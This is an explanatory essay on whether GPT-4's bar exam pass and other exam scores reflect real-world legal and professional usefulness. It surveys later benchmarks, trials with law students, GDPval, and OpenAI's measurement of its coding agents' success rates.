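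GPT-4's pass is not in serious doubt. Its score of 298 is 28 points above the most common pass mark, 270, and 25 above the highest, Arizona's 273. It would have fallen below 270 only if it had earned fewer than 112 points on the written half, an average mark of less than about 3.4 out of 6. For it to have deserved a mark that low, the graders would have had to overrate its answers by more than 0.8 of a mark on average. Martínez agreed that only wildly inaccurate essay scores could overturn the pass.

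### How later models do on law exams

Much smaller models can now do better on the MBE than GPT-3.5 did. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 8B, an open model, on what they describe as the same questions that Katz and colleagues used. They first trained it on a single graphics card, using 20 practice questions from each subject. Its median score across different prompts and settings was 54%, and the best combination reached 67%, about the same as the human average.

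The strongest models now do much better than GPT-4 did on comparable exams. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compared models with the top-scoring human candidates on four Indian law exams, including those for judges in Delhi. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human score on every exam, by an average of 7.6 to 25.3 points. GPT-5 Chat beat it on two exams, matched it on one and fell 14.3 points short on the other. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell short by 24.9 to 76.8 points. All four exams were objective tests, the format in which GPT-4 had also done best.

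Models have improved on written law answers too. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly outperformed its predecessor on both multiple-choice and open questions from LEXam, a collection of law exam questions. However, another language model marked the open answers.

A Stanford study used human experts and blind marking, which the original bar exam test largely lacked. Sixteen law professors answered 40 questions on contract law, then judged a mix of their colleagues' answers and AI answers without knowing which was which. They preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons, according to *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026). The study covered only contract law, which was also GPT-4's best subject on the MBE.

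Researchers need the original model to repeat the original bar exam test. In April 2024, Katz and colleagues wrote that the same version of GPT-4, or a very similar one, was still commercially available, but OpenAI has released many newer models since and may have withdrawn it. The disputed part of the result can be checked without the model, because Katz and colleagues posted GPT-4's written answers online along with the marks. Trained bar examiners could grade those answers blind, alongside essays by real candidates.

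## Do exam scores predict useful work, and how have companies used them since?

A bar exam tests a small part of what a lawyer needs to be able to do. Examiners cannot follow every candidate through a year of practice, so they set an exam and assume that people who do well on it also have broader legal skills. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability people take it to measure. GPT-4 passed the exam, but it is unclear whether a pass means the same for a language model as for a law graduate.

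### Why a model's score may mean something different

People who do well on exams tend to have wider skills too, because both come from the same training. A graduate who can apply contract law to an unfamiliar set of facts has usually spent years reading cases, and uses that knowledge again when a client brings in a contract. A language model may reach the same answer with less reasoning, because its training data contains far more text than anyone could read, much of it similar to exam questions. If so, its score is weaker evidence that it could handle a problem unlike those in its data.

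Narayanan and Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil that any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work. Training on past exams could therefore make a model look more useful than it is, even if every question on the test were new. A model asked to analyse a new judicial decision, for example, would have much less in its training data to draw on. They credited the linguist Emily Bender with the general point that tests designed for people lack construct validity when given to bots.

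Some of the evidence for this view doesn't depend on memorised questions. *Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023) described experiments by Taylor Webb, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Webb wrote a number-sequence version of a standard picture-puzzle reasoning test from scratch, so that its questions could not be in any training data. GPT-3 outscored undergraduates on some of his tests. He then gave it a story that hinted at a way to move objects between containers, and asked it to move gumballs from one bowl to another with household items. It mostly proposed elaborate schemes that could not work, although Webb said children solve the task easily.

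A person who beat undergraduates at abstract puzzles would almost certainly manage the gumball task too. GPT-3 failed it, which shows that a model can have one ability without another that usually accompanies it in people. Melanie Mitchell objected that the number version of the puzzles was easier than the original because it removed the visual part, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks. GPT-3 was also a weaker model than GPT-4.

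Martínez objected more narrowly that the Uniform Bar Exam tests general legal principles rather than any one state's law, and that lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions for a living. He also argued that GPT-4 had in effect taken a closed-book exam with the books open, because it had stored so much of their content in training. He thought the essays, where GPT-4 did worse than on the multiple-choice questions, came closest to a lawyer's daily work.

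Most of these objections would also apply to a human candidate with an excellent memory. Legal scholars questioned whether the bar exam measures readiness to practise long before any model took it. Bender's point is more specific to machines, because it would hold even for an exam that predicted human performance perfectly.

### What GPT-4 gained outside exams

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 also outperformed GPT-3.5 on tests other than exams, which is evidence against the idea that it had merely absorbed more exam material. GPT-4 solved 67.0% of a set of Python programming tasks, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5, and scored 80.9 on a test of reading comprehension and arithmetic, up from 64.1. The score on grade-school mathematics problems rose from 57.1% to 92.0%, although OpenAI had put some of that benchmark's practice problems in GPT-4's training data. These gains are weaker evidence about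 useful work, because these tests also consist of short questions with answers that a computer can check.

OpenAI also compared the models on 5,214 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT or to OpenAI's interface for software developers. Human labellers saw one answer from each model, in random order and without knowing which model had written which, and judged whether each was what the user would have wanted. They preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the prompts.

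Labellers would prefer each of two equally good models about half the time, so 70.2% is a solid improvement, though much less dramatic than OpenAI's claim of a jump from the 10th to the 90th percentile on the bar exam. A customer who switched to GPT-4 would often have got a better answer, but the labellers did not prefer GPT-4's answer on about three prompts in ten.

However, part of the contrast comes from the two results being on different scales. Examiners choose questions that separate strong candidates from weak ones. Many everyday requests are easy enough for both models to answer well, which leaves the labeller to choose on style. OpenAI did remove greetings and very common prompts, where the models would have had even less chance to differ. OpenAI does not describe the labellers as specialists, so they may have missed errors in technical answers that a bar examiner would have caught.

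Later research supports the idea that models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of which tested capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning. They ranked the models on each benchmark and compared the rankings. Rankings on benchmarks for different capabilities often agreed about as closely as rankings on benchmarks for the same capability.

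This finding helps both sides. A high score on a knowledge test is some evidence that a model will also do well on a reasoning test, as defenders of exam scores would expect. But a test labelled "reasoning" may not measure reasoning in particular. Desai and colleagues sometimes found closer agreement between benchmarks with a similar design, such as the same answer format, than between benchmarks for the same ability.

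Some of the agreement probably arose because larger models do better at almost everything, and the models with published sizes ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers left out benchmarks that needed human marking or more than one exchange with the model, so their result doesn't extend to long pieces of work. They also didn't compare models with people, and an exam could rank models correctly but still be a poor guide to how any of them compares with a lawyer.

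Another defence of exam scores is that recall is useful in itself. Lawyers consult books at work, and a client has no reason to mind where a correct answer came from, though Martínez's "open-book" point is a good reason not to treat GPT-4 and a human candidate as equals. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that shallow reasoning may be enough for some tasks, and expected GPT-4 to help with laborious, low-stakes work. They wanted researchers to study professionals using AI in their jobs instead of comparing a professional with a bot.

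### Trials with law students

Three of the four professors who had marked ChatGPT's Minnesota law exams ran such a study with GPT-4 in the summer of 2023. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, gave 60 law students four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work: drafting a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit), a contract, a section of an employee handbook and a memo to a client. They randomly assigned whether each student could use GPT-4 on each task, trained the students for several hours and marked the results blind.

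GPT-4 made little difference to quality. On a 4.0 grading scale, it raised the average mark by 0.17, 0.24 and 0.07 on three of the tasks and lowered it by 0.07 on the other. The average of the four changes is:

(0.17 + 0.24 + 0.07 − 0.07) / 4 ≈ 0.10

The gap between a B and a B+ is usually about 0.33, so this is less than a third of a grade step. Time savings were larger and more consistent, ranging from 11.8% to 32.1%. Where GPT-4 improved quality, the weakest students gained most.

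GPT-4 had outscored most human candidates on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam, yet in the trial it mainly made students faster and hardly improved their legal analysis. These results suggest that the exam score is not a simple measure of how much the model helps with legal work. The trial measured students working with the model, though, and they may have ignored good suggestions or accepted bad ones. Choi and colleagues regarded the productivity gains as a lower limit, because practising lawyers would have months to learn to use such tools and the tools were improving.

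In an earlier experiment closer to the exam format, Choi and Schwarcz gave law school exams to students with and without access to GPT-4 (*AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, 2023). The model helped significantly with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essay questions, a split similar to the one in its own bar exam results. The researchers later acknowledged that the groups of students were not perfectly matched.

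Newer tools have improved quality more. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, and Vincent AI, a legal assistant that bases its answers on legal sources. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 students from two universities each completed six tasks, two without AI and two with each tool. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. Productivity also rose significantly on five of the six tasks, by 50% to 130%.

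Vincent AI achieved this without increasing the number of hallucinations, which are facts or sources that a model makes up. Citing an invented case is one of the worst mistakes a lawyer can make with an AI tool, but a multiple-choice exam gives a model almost no opportunity to invent one, because each answer is a single letter. The bar essays give it more opportunity, although human candidates write them without a law library and examiners do not expect full citations.

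Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a further trial, in which four professors at the university tested whether using AI weakens reasoning skills in about 100 students. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reported that overall performance improved by nearly 60%. Students who used AI early in their work understood the underlying legal principles just as well later on.

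Daniel Schwarcz was an author of all four studies, and all of them used students, so trials by other researchers with practising lawyers would strengthen the evidence. The studies also test the value of exam scores only indirectly. A direct test would give many models both the bar exam and a set of legal tasks, then check whether the models with the best exam scores also produced the best work.

### Exam scores after GPT-4

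Four months after GPT-4's release, OpenAI's rival Anthropic also opened a launch announcement with exam scores. *Claude 2* (2023) reported that the new model had answered 76.5% of the bar exam's multiple-choice questions correctly, up from 73.0% for Claude 1.3. GPT-4 had averaged 75.7%. The announcement also reported that Claude 2 scored above the 90th percentile on the GRE's reading and writing sections and near the median in quantitative reasoning.

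GPT-4's launch probably influenced Anthropic's choice of exams, because both had been in OpenAI's table and Anthropic gave them a similarly prominent place. The influence is not certain, because Katz and Bommarito's work on GPT-3.5 had already made the bar exam a well-known test for language models.

Anthropic's claims were more limited than OpenAI's. It gave no percentile for the bar exam, and it specified that its GRE comparison was with college students applying to graduate school. But the improvement it led with was only 3.5 percentage points, or seven more right answers on a 200-question test. Martínez had moved GPT-4's score by 8.6 points just by changing the prompt, and Anthropic did not describe its prompts in the announcement. Claude 2 had improved much more on a set of Python programming tasks, from 56.0% to 71.2%, but Anthropic reported that result three paragraphs later.

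Academic researchers also kept using exams. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced or substantially changed a language model benchmark, nearly all from 2020 to 2024. Of the benchmarks, 38.2% used material from human exams or other existing sources, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure (construct validity), and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Some of these percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers assessed the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

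Bean and colleagues use the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, to illustrate how an exam that works well for people can be misleading when given to language models. The contest does not allow calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Language models can struggle with arithmetic on larger numbers, and a high AIME score would not reveal this. Human exams also rarely repeat a question in different wordings, so they don't test whether a model's answer depends on the phrasing.

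OpenAI has itself noted that passing a famous test can change little. In the popular version of the Turing test, a machine passes if people cannot tell it from a human in conversation. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) described this as a milestone that models had already passed, after which "not much about the world changed".

### Measuring work directly

By then, OpenAI had built a benchmark from professional work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, contrasted this benchmark with those "in the style of an academic test". They chose 44 occupations, mostly done on a computer, from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks might call for a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a design file, and would take an expert about seven hours on average.

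For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

That figure is slightly further from parity than it looks, because it includes ties. Suppose that a model was exactly as good as the experts and that 10% of comparisons were ties. The model would win half of the remaining 90%, and its score would be:

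45% + 10% = 55%

Human graders also agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Some could probably recognise a model by its style, and Grok 4 occasionally referred to itself by name. But OpenAI had little reason to favour the winner, a competitor's model. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

GDPval exposed faults that a client would notice immediately but a multiple-choice exam would not test. GPT-5 lost comparisons mainly because of formatting errors. Before Patwardhan and colleagues added instructions to check the layout, more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. The new instructions removed the squares, cut the PowerPoint figure to 64% and raised the model's win rate by five percentage points.

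GDPval still resembles an exam in other ways. Each task comes with exact instructions and the necessary files, and the model gets one attempt. Professionals often have to work out what the task is, sometimes by asking colleagues or clients. The researchers left out tasks that depended on such conversations, and found that models did worse when the prompt contained less context.

A year later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how much AI agents were speeding up the company's own research. Agents are models that carry out a series of steps on a computer by themselves. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results, which OpenAI grouped by its estimate of how long each task would take a person.

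| Estimated time for a person | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied widely by type of work. OpenAI estimated 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. An overall average would hide that difference, much as GPT-4's bar exam result drew attention away from its low grades in AP English.

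Measuring success on real assignments avoids the question of whether a test resembles the job, but it has other problems. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement, because the tasks are internal to OpenAI. The mix of tasks can also change from month to month. The success rate would understate the agents' improvement if researchers gave them harder work as trust grew, and overstate it if researchers learned to pick tasks that suited them. Success on assignments of a few hours also may not carry over to research with no fixed goal. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reported that leading agents performed poorly at such research, but left open whether AI would need that ability to automate its own improvement.
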